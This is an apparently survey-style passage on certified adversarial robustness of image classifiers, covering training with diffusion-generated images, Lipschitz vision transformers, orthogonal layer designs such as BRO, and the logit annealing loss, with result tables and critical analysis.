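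They also checked whether the diffusion model was merely copying its training set. For each generated image, they found the most similar image among equal numbers of training, test and other generated images. The match was a training image in 29% of cases and a test image in another 29%, so the generated images were as close to test images, which the model was not trained on, as to training images. By contrast, images made with mixup, a standard technique that blends pairs of training images, were closest to a training image 90% of the time.

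The benefit was smaller on full ImageNet. At ℓ∞ radius 4/255, five million generated images added 0.9 points for a 152-layer network and 0.2 points for a 50-layer one.

### Four certified architectures

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, tried the same approach on certified networks. They chose the two leading architectures for each norm from a public leaderboard. For ℓ2 perturbations, these were LiResNet, trained with GloRo, and LOT, a convolutional network with orthogonal layers.

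The experiments with ℓ∞ perturbations used an ℓ∞-distance network and SortNet. Each unit of an ℓ∞-distance network outputs the largest absolute difference between its input values and a learned vector, plus a bias. Changing every input value by at most ε changes this output by at most ε, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. A prediction therefore stays the same under any perturbation smaller than half its margin, which is the gap between the two highest class scores. A SortNet unit sorts the absolute differences by size and takes a weighted sum of them, with weights whose magnitudes sum to at most 1.

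The generated images came from a newer diffusion model, EDM, trained only on the CIFAR training set. Altstidl and colleagues generated sets of 50,000 to 10 million images and trained on a mix of 30% real and 70% generated images. Each epoch still contained 50,000 images in total, regardless of the size of the generated set. The researchers also trained for two to three times as many epochs as in the original papers.

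The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 36/255 or ℓ∞ radius 8/255, for the largest version of each network. The CIFAR-10 rows use the longest training runs, and the SortNet rows come from training without dropout.

| Dataset | Network | Norm | Real images only | With generated images | Gain in certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LOT | ℓ2 | 76.62% / 64.39% | 81.42% / 69.05% | 4.66 points |
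| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | ℓ2 | 79.33% / 65.21% | 80.28% / 68.12% | 2.91 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞-distance | ℓ∞ | 57.19% / 34.00% | 62.02% / 37.53% | 3.53 points |
| CIFAR-10 | SortNet | ℓ∞ | 54.81% / 36.50% | 54.75% / 41.78% | 5.28 points |
| CIFAR-100 | LOT | ℓ2 | 46.60% / 32.92% | 50.68% / 36.56% | 3.64 points |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | ℓ2 | 51.57% / 36.41% | 51.71% / 38.90% | 2.49 points |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞-distance | ℓ∞ | 25.99% / 9.36% | 27.73% / 10.47% | 1.11 points |
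| CIFAR-100 | SortNet | ℓ∞ | 24.93% / 9.20% | 27.58% / 17.28% | 8.08 points |

Certified accuracy rose in every case. SortNet's 41.78% is well above the roughly 35% that interval training reached on CIFAR-10 at this radius. But Altstidl and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and they estimate that a different random seed or training schedule can change the result by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The CIFAR-100 gain for the ℓ∞-distance network is barely larger than that.

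Training on generated images improved LOT mainly by raising its clean accuracy, while SortNet's clean accuracy stayed the same and its certified radii grew. Increasing LOT's training from 200 to 600 epochs raised its certified accuracy from 67.6% to 69.1% with generated images, but left it at about 64.5% without them.

### Dropout and the generalization gap

SortNet normally trains with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network to prevent overfitting. When SortNet trained on only real images for 3,000 epochs, removing dropout lowered certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4%. It also widened the generalization gap, the difference between clean accuracy on training and test images, from 4.2 to 12.9 points. With generated images, removing dropout raised certified accuracy from 41.3% to 41.7%. The extra images already prevented overfitting, so dropout only restricted the network.

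SortNet's gain of 5.28 points is partly due to a weak baseline. The best SortNet trained on real images used dropout and certified 39.7%, so the improvement over it is only 2.1 points. The near doubling of certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 may also be partly due to a weak baseline, because Altstidl and colleagues report no run with dropout on that dataset.

Across the four architectures, certified accuracy tended to rise more when generated images closed more of the generalization gap. This suggests that the images help mainly by reducing overfitting. It would also explain why adding more images eventually stops helping, since they can't reduce a gap that has already closed.

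### Little gain beyond a million images

Altstidl and colleagues tested 21 combinations of network size and training length for the two ℓ2 architectures. Increasing the generated set from one million to ten million images changed certified accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.4 points, with an average gain of 0.1. Accuracy plateaued at every network size. Their preprint, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), instead described the same results as showing that one million was not optimal in most cases. A larger set did usually give the highest score, but the difference was smaller than the variation they attribute to random seeds.

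They contrast this plateau with adversarial training, where Gowal and colleagues gained about 2.6 points by going from one million to 100 million images. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Gowal and colleagues also increased training from 400 to 2,000 epochs.

Altstidl and colleagues suggest two reasons for the plateau. One is a theoretical result that the training loss of 1-Lipschitz networks converges to the test loss as the dataset grows. The other is Bayes error, the error that even the best possible classifier makes because some inputs are ambiguous. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) use Bayes error to derive an upper limit on certified accuracy. On every dataset they tested, this limit was above the best certified accuracy achieved.

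The convergence result is a more plausible explanation than Bayes error for the plateau at 69% on CIFAR-10. It implies that a large enough dataset removes overfitting, after which only a better network or better training can raise accuracy. Bayes error cannot explain the plateau, because a different network has since certified 78.1% of the same test images at the same radius.

### Why interval training got worse

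Altstidl and colleagues also tried training on generated images with MTL-IBP, which averages an attack loss and an interval loss. The next table shows clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 with equal weight on the two losses. For entries with an asterisk, they stopped verification after 24 hours, so the figures cover only the test images processed by then.

| Generated images | 260 epochs | 520 epochs |
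|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% / 35.1% | 54.7% / 36.0% |
| 50,000 | 55.5% / 34.1% | 55.6% / 34.7% |
| 100,000 | 57.7% / 32.0% | 55.9% / 34.6% |
| 200,000 | 66.0% / 21.1%* | 57.3% / 33.1% |
| 500,000 | 79.3% / 0.3%* | 68.6% / 17.6%* |
| 1 million | software error | 79.1% / 0.5%* |
| 5 million | 94.6% / 0.0% | 94.6% / 0.0%* |
| 10 million | 94.8% / 0.0% | 95.1% / 0.0% |

With generated data, the certified accuracy of MTL-IBP fell to zero while its clean accuracy rose to the level of an ordinary network. Reducing the weight on the interval loss to 0.05 did not prevent the collapse. Runs with 0% certified accuracy often finished quickly because a simple attack had already found counterexamples, so a weak verifier was not to blame. Altstidl and colleagues conclude that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from generated data, but they do not explain the collapse.

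The figures suggest a problem with the training schedule. Doubling both the number of generated images and the number of epochs, for example from 500,000 images and 260 epochs to one million and 520, barely changes the accuracies. Training usually increases the perturbation radius gradually. If the software timed this increase by passes over the enlarged dataset while the total number of training steps stayed fixed, the radius would still have been close to zero when training on the largest sets ended. That would produce an ordinary, non-robust network, as observed. Nobody has tested this explanation, so it remains unclear whether generated images can help interval training.

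### Choosing and mixing the images

In the *Recipe* paper, Hu and colleagues measured how much the selection of generated images matters. They used a LiResNet with additional orthogonalized dense layers. They filtered the images by scoring each one with the probability an ordinary classifier gave to its intended label, then discarding the lowest-scoring 20%. The table gives certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 36/255. IDDPM is an older diffusion model than EDM.

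| Generator | Filtered | Real to generated images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| IDDPM | No | 1:1 | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| IDDPM | Yes | 1:1 | 75.9% | 47.6% |
| EDM | No | 1:1 | 76.1% | 47.3% |
| EDM | Yes | 1:1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| EDM | Yes | 1:2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| EDM | Yes | 1:3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| EDM | Yes | generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |

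Filtering added 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 to 1.2 on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues explain that the generator more often produces images that don't match their labels when there are more classes. The filter relied on the classifier pretrained on other images, so this part of the gain depends on outside data. But unfiltered images from the older generator had already added 6.4 and 7.5 points, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the filter.

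Training on generated images alone gave much better results than training on real images alone. Altstidl and colleagues found the same for the two architectures on which they varied the mix of real and generated images.

Hu and colleagues explain the benefit differently. They argue that underfitted Lipschitz networks waste capacity memorising hard images, such as outliers and those close to a class boundary. Generated images are easier to classify on average, so more of the network's capacity goes into learning a robust boundary. This explanation seems to conflict with the evidence from Altstidl and colleagues that generated images work by reducing overfitting.

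### Real images and generated ones

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found a much stronger effect of data. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of the real CIFAR-10 training images, doubling the epochs each time they halved the number of images to keep computation equal. Each doubling of the dataset raised certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 36/255 by about 5 points. Increasing computation alone helped much less. Over a wider range of data, including MNIST and CIFAR-100, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve, flat at very small dataset sizes and flattening again as accuracy approached 100%.

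They also give a theoretical reason why robust classification may need far more data than ordinary classification. In their example, each input has many coordinates equal to +1 or −1 and one tiny extra coordinate. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of the large coordinates, and the sign of the tiny coordinate also indicates the label. An ordinary classifier can use that sign alone, but a small perturbation can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule one combination at a time. With 50,000 examples and 22 large coordinates, the training set would cover at most 1.2% of the 4.2 million combinations, and the robust classifier would have to guess the rest.

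CIFAR-10 has a similar property to some extent. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the total variance. An ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy on what remained. In another version of the dataset, they removed all of these directions except the top 16. An ordinary network reached 86% test accuracy on these images, but a robust one reached only 35% certified accuracy.

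Generated images add much less than 5 points per doubling of the dataset. Adding one million of them to CIFAR-10 multiplies its size by 21, or about 4.4 doublings. LOT gained 4.5 points from this, or about one point per doubling, and only 0.1 points from the next 3.3 doublings.

These results are compatible because the two studies varied different kinds of data over different ranges. Prach and Lampert used up to 50,000 real images, each of which adds information about the true distribution. Altstidl and colleagues started with all 50,000 and added images generated by a model trained on the same photographs. Such a model helps only to the extent that it generalises correctly beyond them. The theorem covers this case because it applies to every learning algorithm, including one that trains a generator first. In the artificial example, a generator could not infer the correct label for a combination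 missing from its training data.

Network capacity may also limit the benefit of generated images. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, in one case even at an ℓ2 radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. They conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck when training on 50,000 images, but expect larger networks to help once there is far more data. With a million generated images, the networks trained by Altstidl and colleagues were no longer much more accurate on training images than on test images. A network can therefore overfit 50,000 photographs and underfit a much larger set, which would reconcile the two explanations of why generated images help.

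Prach and Lampert report that their scaling trend also holds for larger datasets that include generated images. This agrees with the rise that Altstidl and colleagues measured up to about one million images. Neither study trained on more than 50,000 real CIFAR-10 images, so it is unknown whether more real images would still add 5 points per doubling.

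## 2021–2026: certified training of vision transformers

The networks that gained certified accuracy from generated images were mostly convolutional. By then, much of ordinary image classification had moved to vision transformers, an architecture adapted from language models. Large pretrained vision transformers exceed 80% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 45.6% for the certified LiResNet, so several groups tried to certify them.

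A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. A 224×224-pixel image with 16×16-pixel patches gives 196 tokens. The tokens pass through a series of blocks, each with two residual branches. The first branch, self-attention, mixes information between tokens. The second, a feed-forward network, processes each token separately using two dense layers with a nonlinearity between them. Layer normalization keeps the values in each token at a standard scale.

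In self-attention, three learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score. The softmax function exponentiates a token's scores and divides each result by their sum, giving positive weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the weighted average of all the values. Attention weights are hard to bound because they depend on the image, whereas a convolution's weights are the same for every image.

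### Why dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant

Suppose there are three tokens, 0, s and −s, and each serves as its own query, key and value. The first token's scores are all zero, so it gives each token a weight of one third and its output is 0. If an adversary raises the first token to 0.1, its scores become 0.01, 0.1s and −0.1s. The table shows the effect on the first token's output.

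| s | New weight on the token s | Change in output | Output change divided by input change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 5.8 | 58 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1,000 |

As s grows, the weight shifts to one token faster and the output moves further. The slope at the starting point is exactly (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 6,667 for s = 100. Because s has no upper limit, no finite constant bounds the slope.

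In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm. When one token is zero, the derivative contains a term proportional to the variance of the tokens, which can be arbitrarily large. The result still holds when bias terms are added to the queries and keys.

Pixel values are bounded, so a finite Lipschitz constant exists for real images. But according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds on it grow with the number of tokens and the size of the inputs. In the example, doubling s roughly quadruples the slope. A certificate for a deep transformer would have to track how large the activations can become at every block.

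Layer normalization fails at the opposite extreme, when a token's values are nearly equal, because it subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The tokens (0.001, −0.001) and (−0.001, 0.001) become (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the distance between them grows by a factor of 1,000. With values a hundred times smaller, the factor is 100,000.

Software usually adds a small constant to the variance to avoid division by zero, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite but still large. If the added constant is one millionth, the slope can reach 1,000, and twelve blocks with two normalization layers each would contribute a factor of up to 10⁷² to the product bound.

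### Interval bounds through attention

Interval bounds do not require a global Lipschitz constant, so they can handle attention on images with bounded pixel values. However, they are loose because attention multiplies intervals by each other, whereas a convolution multiplies them by fixed weights. In attention, queries are multiplied by keys to compute the scores, and attention weights are multiplied by values to compute the output, with uncertainty in both factors each time.

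The softmax adds another source of slack. If two tokens have scores between −1 and 1, each weight is between 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens have the value 1, their weighted average is always 1, but interval arithmetic puts it between 0.24 and 1.76 because it ignores that the weights add up to 1. Linear relaxation can recover some of this dependence, but it needs linear bounds for every product, exponential and division.

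The scores of a single attention head also require many products, about 2.5 million at the common size of 196 tokens and 64 values per query. By comparison, the whole ImageNet64 network of Gowal and colleagues had 1.8 million hidden units. Most work on certified vision transformers has instead tried to make attention Lipschitz.

### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. Their L2 attention also uses the same matrix for queries and keys, so each token's score for itself is 0, the highest possible. With these scores, the weights of distant tokens shrink much faster than their values grow. In the three-token example, the tokens at s and −s start with scores of −s². At s = 10 their weights are practically zero, and raising the first token by 0.1 moves its output by only 0.1.

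If queries and keys have separate matrices, L2 attention can again have an unbounded slope. The shared matrix therefore takes away some of the layer's freedom, but the greater cost is in the bound. For ℓ2 perturbations and N tokens, the Lipschitz bound contains the factor

√N·(4w + 1), where w solves w·exp(w + 1) = N − 1.

For a 224-pixel image, this factor is 66 with 32-pixel patches (49 tokens), 189 with 16-pixel patches (196 tokens) and 501 with 8-pixel patches (784 tokens). The full bound also includes the norms of the weight matrices and shrinks as the number of values per head grows. Smaller patches therefore weaken a transformer's certificate, although they usually make the transformer more accurate.

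Kim and colleagues used this proved upper bound to build invertible networks, not to certify predictions. They tested the networks on modelling text one character at a time.

### Cosine attention and centre normalization

*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced every part of the transformer that lacks a Lipschitz constant. Its attention layer rescales each query, key and value to a length of about 1 before taking dot products, so large tokens can no longer produce large scores. A small number ε inside the rescaling prevents division by zero.

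The proved ℓ2 bound for this layer grows with N², much faster than that of L2 attention. Its largest term is

2N(N − 1)·ντ·‖W_K‖/√ε,

where ν and τ are adjustable scales and W_K is the key matrix. The Swin transformer, on which one version of LipsFormer is based, computes attention within windows of 7×7 tokens. N is then 49, and 2N(N − 1) is 4,704. Attention over all 196 tokens would raise it to 76,440. An ε of one millionth would multiply either figure by another 1,000.

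Qi and colleagues replace layer normalization with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. When its learned multipliers are 1, CenterNorm has a Lipschitz constant of D/(D − 1), where D is the number of values per token. Qi and colleagues round this to 1, which is reasonable for studying stability, but a strict certificate would need to include the difference at every layer. The network also loses the rescaling that keeps activations at a similar size.

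They also multiply each residual branch by a small factor, such as 0.1 at the start of training. If each of 24 branches were 1-Lipschitz, a factor of 0.1 would make them multiply the bound by about 10 in total instead of 17 million. But small factors weaken the branches, the same problem that limited conventional residual blocks in certified convolutional networks.

The smaller Swin-based LipsFormer reached 82.7% clean accuracy on ImageNet, and a version based on another transformer reached 83.5%. Both trained without the usual gradual increase of the learning rate. LipsFormer was designed for stable training, and Qi and colleagues guarantee its Lipschitz bound only at initialization, though they note that limiting certain scaling parameters would preserve it during training. They report no certified accuracy at any radius, so their results do not show whether a Lipschitz transformer can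 be both accurate and certifiably robust.

### Constraining a pretrained transformer

Training a large transformer takes a lot of computation, so *CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) started from pretrained weights. It first replaced dot-product attention with L2 attention and retrained the ImageNet networks for 40 to 70 epochs. The switch to L2 attention lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.7 points.

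CertViT then alternates two steps in each layer. One moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, which sets small weights to zero and tends to reduce the layer's Lipschitz constant. The other adjusts the weights to keep the layer's outputs on training images close to those of the original network. Layers can go through this process in parallel, and a final round of training recovers some of the lost accuracy.

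The table gives results at ℓ2 radius 36/255. Gupta and Verma measured ImageNet accuracy under PGD on 1,000 images.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean | Under PGD | Certified | Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 4.1 million | 75.1% | 42.7% | 33.1% | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT | 4.9 million | 46.2% | 21.6% | 9.1% | 12.1 |
| TinyImageNet | ViT | 9.1 million | 36.3% | 13.1% | 2.3% | 13.2 |
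| ImageNet | ViT-T/16 | 5.2 million | 57.9% | 32.4% | 21.7% | 10.9 |
| ImageNet | DeiT-T | 5.2 million | 67.2% | 31.6% | 17.3% | 13.6 |
| ImageNet | ViT-S/16 | 20.2 million | 69.2% | 51.3% | 0% | 72.9 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 79.2 million | 73.2% | 59.3% | 0% | 1,720 |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/16 | 278.4 million | 77.8% | 74.8% | 0% | 1.7 billion |

On MNIST, the transformer had 97.8% clean accuracy and 54.5% certified accuracy at radius 1.58. Gupta and Verma tried 14 networks on ImageNet, but could certify images with only the two smallest. They attribute this to a very loose bound that grows with depth and the number of parameters.

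Certified accuracy is low for different reasons in small and large networks. The small network on TinyImageNet was vulnerable to attack. PGD reduced its accuracy to 13.1%, so even a perfect bound could not have certified more than that. ViT-L/16 kept 74.8% accuracy under PGD, but with a Lipschitz constant of 1.7 billion, an image would need a margin of about 340 million to be certified at this radius.

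Constraining ViT-T/16 reduced its estimated Lipschitz constant from about 2 × 10²⁷ to 10.9, but its accuracy under PGD attacks rose only from 28.2% to 32.4%. The original estimate was therefore almost useless for predicting how the network responded to attacks.

The certified accuracies in the table are estimates too, for three reasons:

- Gupta and Verma obtain the norms of weight matrices by power iteration, which can underestimate them.
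- They give the GELU nonlinearity a constant of 1.12, although its steepest slope is about 1.129. Over 12 blocks, this rounding alone lowers the bound by about 9%.
- Their account of the calculation covers attention, patch embedding and dense layers, but gives no constant for layer normalization.

The first two errors are probably small or easy to correct, but layer normalization could make the true constant many times larger. The 21.7% on ImageNet therefore cannot count as a deterministic guarantee like LiResNet's 35.0%.

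### A direct comparison with LiResNet

Hu and colleagues tested Lipschitz transformers with two replacements for standard attention while developing LiResNet. The first, OLSA, by Xiaojun Xu and others, is a form of self-attention designed to be 1-Lipschitz. The second, a spatial MLP, mixes the tokens with learned weights that are the same for every image, so it is a linear layer whose Lipschitz constant is easy to estimate. Hu and colleagues also replaced the feed-forward layer with a linear residual block in some networks. The table gives certified accuracy for networks with 12 blocks and a width of 256.

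| Replacement for attention | Feed-forward layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLSA | Standard | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| Spatial MLP | Standard | 62.6% | 33.7% |
| Spatial MLP | Linear residual | 63.3% | 36.5% |
| LiResNet, for comparison | – | 66.3% | 37.8% |

Replacing OLSA with the spatial MLP added 6.0 and 5.3 points, while changing the feed-forward layer added 0.7 and 2.8. Attention was therefore the larger obstacle. The best of these nominal transformers had no image-dependent weights, and it still certified fewer images than LiResNet on both datasets.

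Hu and colleagues concluded that the performance of Lipschitz transformers "leaves much to be desired". They blamed the removal of layer normalization and the loose bounds for attention and feed-forward layers. L2 attention was also not competitive in their experiments, though they give no figure for it. They used only 32-pixel images and did not test whether transformers would catch up if they were larger or had more data, the conditions under which they do best in ordinary training.

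### Shifts instead of attention

*LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) took the same idea further by removing the learned mixing weights. Its network, LipShiFT, builds on ShiftViT, an architecture that replaces attention with a shift of some channels to neighbouring positions. A shift has no parameters and can't increase the distance between two inputs, so it is 1-Lipschitz whatever the number of tokens. However, each shift passes information only between neighbours, and the pattern of mixing can't adapt to the image. LipNeXt, the billion-parameter architecture of 2026, also uses shifts in place of attention.

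For the rest of the network, Menon and colleagues combined earlier fixes, using CenterNorm for normalization, MinMax in place of GELU, and linear residual convolutions for the feed-forward layers. They trained with EMMA, a loss that pushes back all rival classes at once. The table compares LipShiFT with the LiResNet of the same size (49 million parameters) at radius 36/255, both trained only on real images. Each pair gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

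| Dataset | LipShiFT | LipShiFT under AutoAttack | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.8% / 63.2% | 65.0% | 81.3% / 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.3% / 34.1% | 37.0% | 55.2% / 38.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 36.2% / 28.1% | 32.1% | 44.6% / 30.6% |

LipShiFT has much higher certified accuracy than CertViT on all three datasets. Its TinyImageNet network is about five times larger than CertViT's. Menon and colleagues say it is nearly half the size, but they list CertViT's network at 91 million parameters, ten times the figure Gupta and Verma give.

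Training against the bound appears to matter more than having a small Lipschitz constant. LipShiFT's constant on CIFAR-10 was 192, while CertViT's ViT-S/16 certified nothing on ImageNet with a constant of 72.9. A constant of 192 requires a margin of about 38 at this radius, and EMMA trains the network to produce margins large enough for its constant.

LipShiFT's certified accuracy is 2.5 to 4.2 points lower than LiResNet's, but its clean accuracy is 8.4 to 11.9 points lower. Its certified accuracy is within four points of its accuracy under AutoAttack. If the certificates are valid, its main weakness is classifying too few images correctly, and a tighter bound would help little. Generated images added only 2.0 points to LipShiFT on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on CIFAR-100, whereas the same proportion of generated images, after filtering, had added 8.9 and 11.1 points to the LiResNet with extra dense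 layers.

The certificates are open to doubt, though. Besides using power iteration, Menon and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz constant by 1 − p, where p is the dropout rate, to account for dropout during training. But dropout is off when the network classifies test images, and PyTorch, which they used, doesn't scale down the activations then. The network's real constant is no smaller, so the correction inflates the certified radius, by 11% at a dropout rate of 0.1 and by a factor of 2.5 at 0.6.

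In their experiments with rates from 0.1 to 0.6, the highest rate gave the lowest clean accuracy but the highest certified accuracy, which they attribute to this correction. The AutoAttack results were consistent with the certified totals in the table, but an attack cannot prove those totals.

Menon and colleagues also trained versions with 21 to 195 million parameters and report that certified accuracy rose with size. The two largest, with 109 and 195 million parameters, had not converged after 800 epochs, so it is unclear how far the trend continues.

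### The state of the evidence in 2026

Brau and colleagues write that they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

Taken literally, this assessment leaves out the CertViT and LipShiFT results at 36/255, a radius at which LiResNet was also tested. It holds if a network must have both a proved Lipschitz bound and attention. CertViT keeps attention but does not account for layer normalization, and LipShiFT has no attention. OLSA comes closest among the networks tested here, but it trailed LiResNet by more than nine points on both CIFAR datasets.

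The assessment also applies only to Lipschitz certificates. Randomized smoothing can certify a transformer without changing its attention layers, but the guarantee is only probabilistic.

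## 2024–2026: Lipschitz networks with a billion parameters

None of the Lipschitz transformers matched LiResNet, and adding more blocks to LiResNet helped little. Later work on larger Lipschitz networks focused on orthogonal weight matrices, which keep the product bound tight. The obstacle was the time and memory needed to keep the weights orthogonal during training.

### The cost of orthogonal weights

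A gradient step almost never leaves a weight matrix orthogonal. Most methods therefore let the optimiser update an unconstrained matrix and compute an orthogonal one from it. Some begin with a skew-symmetric matrix A, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. The matrix exponential exp(A) is then orthogonal, as is the Cayley transform (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. In two dimensions, A contains a single free number θ, and exp(A) is the rotation by θ. Training repeats this computation at every step and has to backpropagate through it. The computation time grows as c³ for a layer with c channels.

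Convolutions need far more computation. After a Fourier transform, a convolution with c channels multiplies the channel values at each spatial frequency by a separate c×c matrix, and all these matrices must be orthogonal. A 3×3 convolution with 256 channels has 590,000 weights. On a 32×32 grid it has 1,024 frequencies, so its matrices contain 67 million numbers, 114 times the number of weights.

Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, put seven kinds of layer into the same convolutional network and trained each version for the same time on one A100 graphics card. Their supplement, *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* (2024), lists how many CIFAR epochs each layer completes in two hours. The table gives these counts as approximate seconds per epoch. With most layers, the small, medium and large networks have about 6, 25 and 100 million parameters.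 The last column gives each layer's best certified accuracy across network sizes on CIFAR-10, at ℓ2 radius 36/255 after 24 hours of training.

| Layer | Main extra computation | Small | Medium | Large | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | Second convolution, power iteration | 9 s | 14 s | 37 s | 65.2% |
| AOL | Rescaling the kernel | 9 s | 20 s | 87 s | 61.5% |
| SLL | Second convolution, rescaling | 10 s | 20 s | 91 s | 62.8% |
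| SOC | Five convolutions to approximate exp(A) | 21 s | 36 s | 94 s | 66.3% |
| BCOP | Building the kernel from orthogonal matrices | 58 s | 77 s | 300 s | 61.5% |
| Cayley | Matrix inverse at each frequency | 34 s | 103 s | 424 s | 61.1% |
| LOT | Inverse square root at each frequency | 106 s | 655 s | out of memory | 64.6% |

CPL, AOL and SLL guarantee only that no distance grows, which takes less computation than exact orthogonality. Computation time grows fastest with network size for Cayley and LOT, the two layers that work on separate frequencies, and the large LOT network did not fit in 80 GB of memory. Most of this extra computation disappears after training, because the final weights need converting only once. SOC is an exception because it applies its series of convolutions to every new image.

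When training time was fixed, larger networks completed fewer epochs, and medium-sized networks usually performed best. SOC's certified accuracy, for example, fell from 66.3% with the medium network to 65.4% with the large one. Each training step had to become faster before larger Lipschitz networks could perform better.

### Cholesky-orthogonalized dense layers

A dense layer has only one matrix to orthogonalize. In the *Recipe* paper, Hu and colleagues therefore added capacity through dense layers at the end of LiResNet. From an unconstrained matrix V they compute VVᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and factor it into LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal. This factorization is the Cholesky decomposition. The layer uses W = L⁻¹V, which is orthogonal because

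WWᵀ = L⁻¹(VVᵀ)(L⁻¹)ᵀ = L⁻¹(LLᵀ)(L⁻¹)ᵀ = I.

Because L is triangular, the method can solve for W one row at a time without computing an inverse. This gives the same result as the Gram–Schmidt process, which takes the rows of V in turn and removes from each the part that lies along earlier rows. Hu and colleagues report that the method is typically twice as fast as the Cayley transform. They orthogonalize I + V instead of V, so a layer starts out close to copying its input when the weights in V are small.

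Eight such layers with 2,048 units each add 34 million parameters to the large LiResNet's 49 million. The convolutions still rely on power iteration. Trained on real images only, the extended network certified 69.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 39.0% of CIFAR-100 images at 36/255, gains of 2.3 and 0.7 points over the large LiResNet. For ImageNet, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists 35.3% for the extended design without generated images, against 35.0% for the original.

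### Block reflector layers

Lai and colleagues returned to the convolutions. Their block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer uses the matrix

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has fewer columns than rows. This W is a reflection. It reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest alone, so the length stays the same. If V is the single column (1, 1), for example, W turns (1, 1) into (−1, −1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged.

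BRO inverts only VᵀV, a square matrix with as many columns as V. If V has half as many columns as there are channels, this takes about an eighth of the arithmetic of inverting a full-sized matrix. A BRO convolution still needs a Fourier transform and a reflection at every frequency. But one evaluation of the formula gives the exact answer, apart from rounding, whereas LOT approximates its inverse square root with ten rounds of Newton's method.

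One reflection cannot represent every orthogonal matrix. A rotation by 30 degrees, for example, requires two reflections in sequence, so the network depends on having several layers. This limitation did not seem to hurt in practice. Lai and colleagues tried different convolutions in LiResNet and trained on CIFAR-10 with generated images. Memory limits allowed only two convolutional layers with LOT and six with Cayley, but all twelve with BRO. Certified accuracy at 36/255 was 76.4% with LOT, 77.7% with Cayley and 78.3% with BRO. The original convolutions with power iteration reached 78.1%, so exact orthogonality by itself barely improved accuracy.

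### The logit annealing loss

The second change in BRONet, Lai and colleagues' network, is its loss function. An earlier loss for Lipschitz networks rewarded a larger margin on every correctly classified image, no matter how large it already was. Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to enlarge all margins at once, so the reward should fade once an image's margin is large enough.

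Their logit annealing loss first subtracts an offset ξ from the score of the correct class, which forces that class to win by a lead. It then divides all the scores by a temperature T and applies the softmax. If p is the resulting probability of the correct class, the loss is

−T(1 − p)^β log p.

Without the factor (1 − p)^β, this would be a scaled cross-entropy loss. With β = 2, for example, the factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.01 at p = 0.9, so images with large margins have little influence on later training.

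Lai and colleagues support the argument with a theorem about network complexity, but its bound is of little use for images. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the theorem bounds complexity by the average norm of the images divided by a margin parameter τ. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a norm of 28, while the complexity cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless τ is very large.

The measurements are more convincing. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the earlier margin reward and 0.284 with logit annealing. The next table shows results on ImageNet, without generated images, as the changes are added one at a time. The new pooling step preserves norms and replaces a learned layer that reduced the grid's size.

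| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with Cholesky layers | 47.3% | 35.3% | 16.9% |
| + logit annealing loss | 47.8% | 36.6% | 18.7% |
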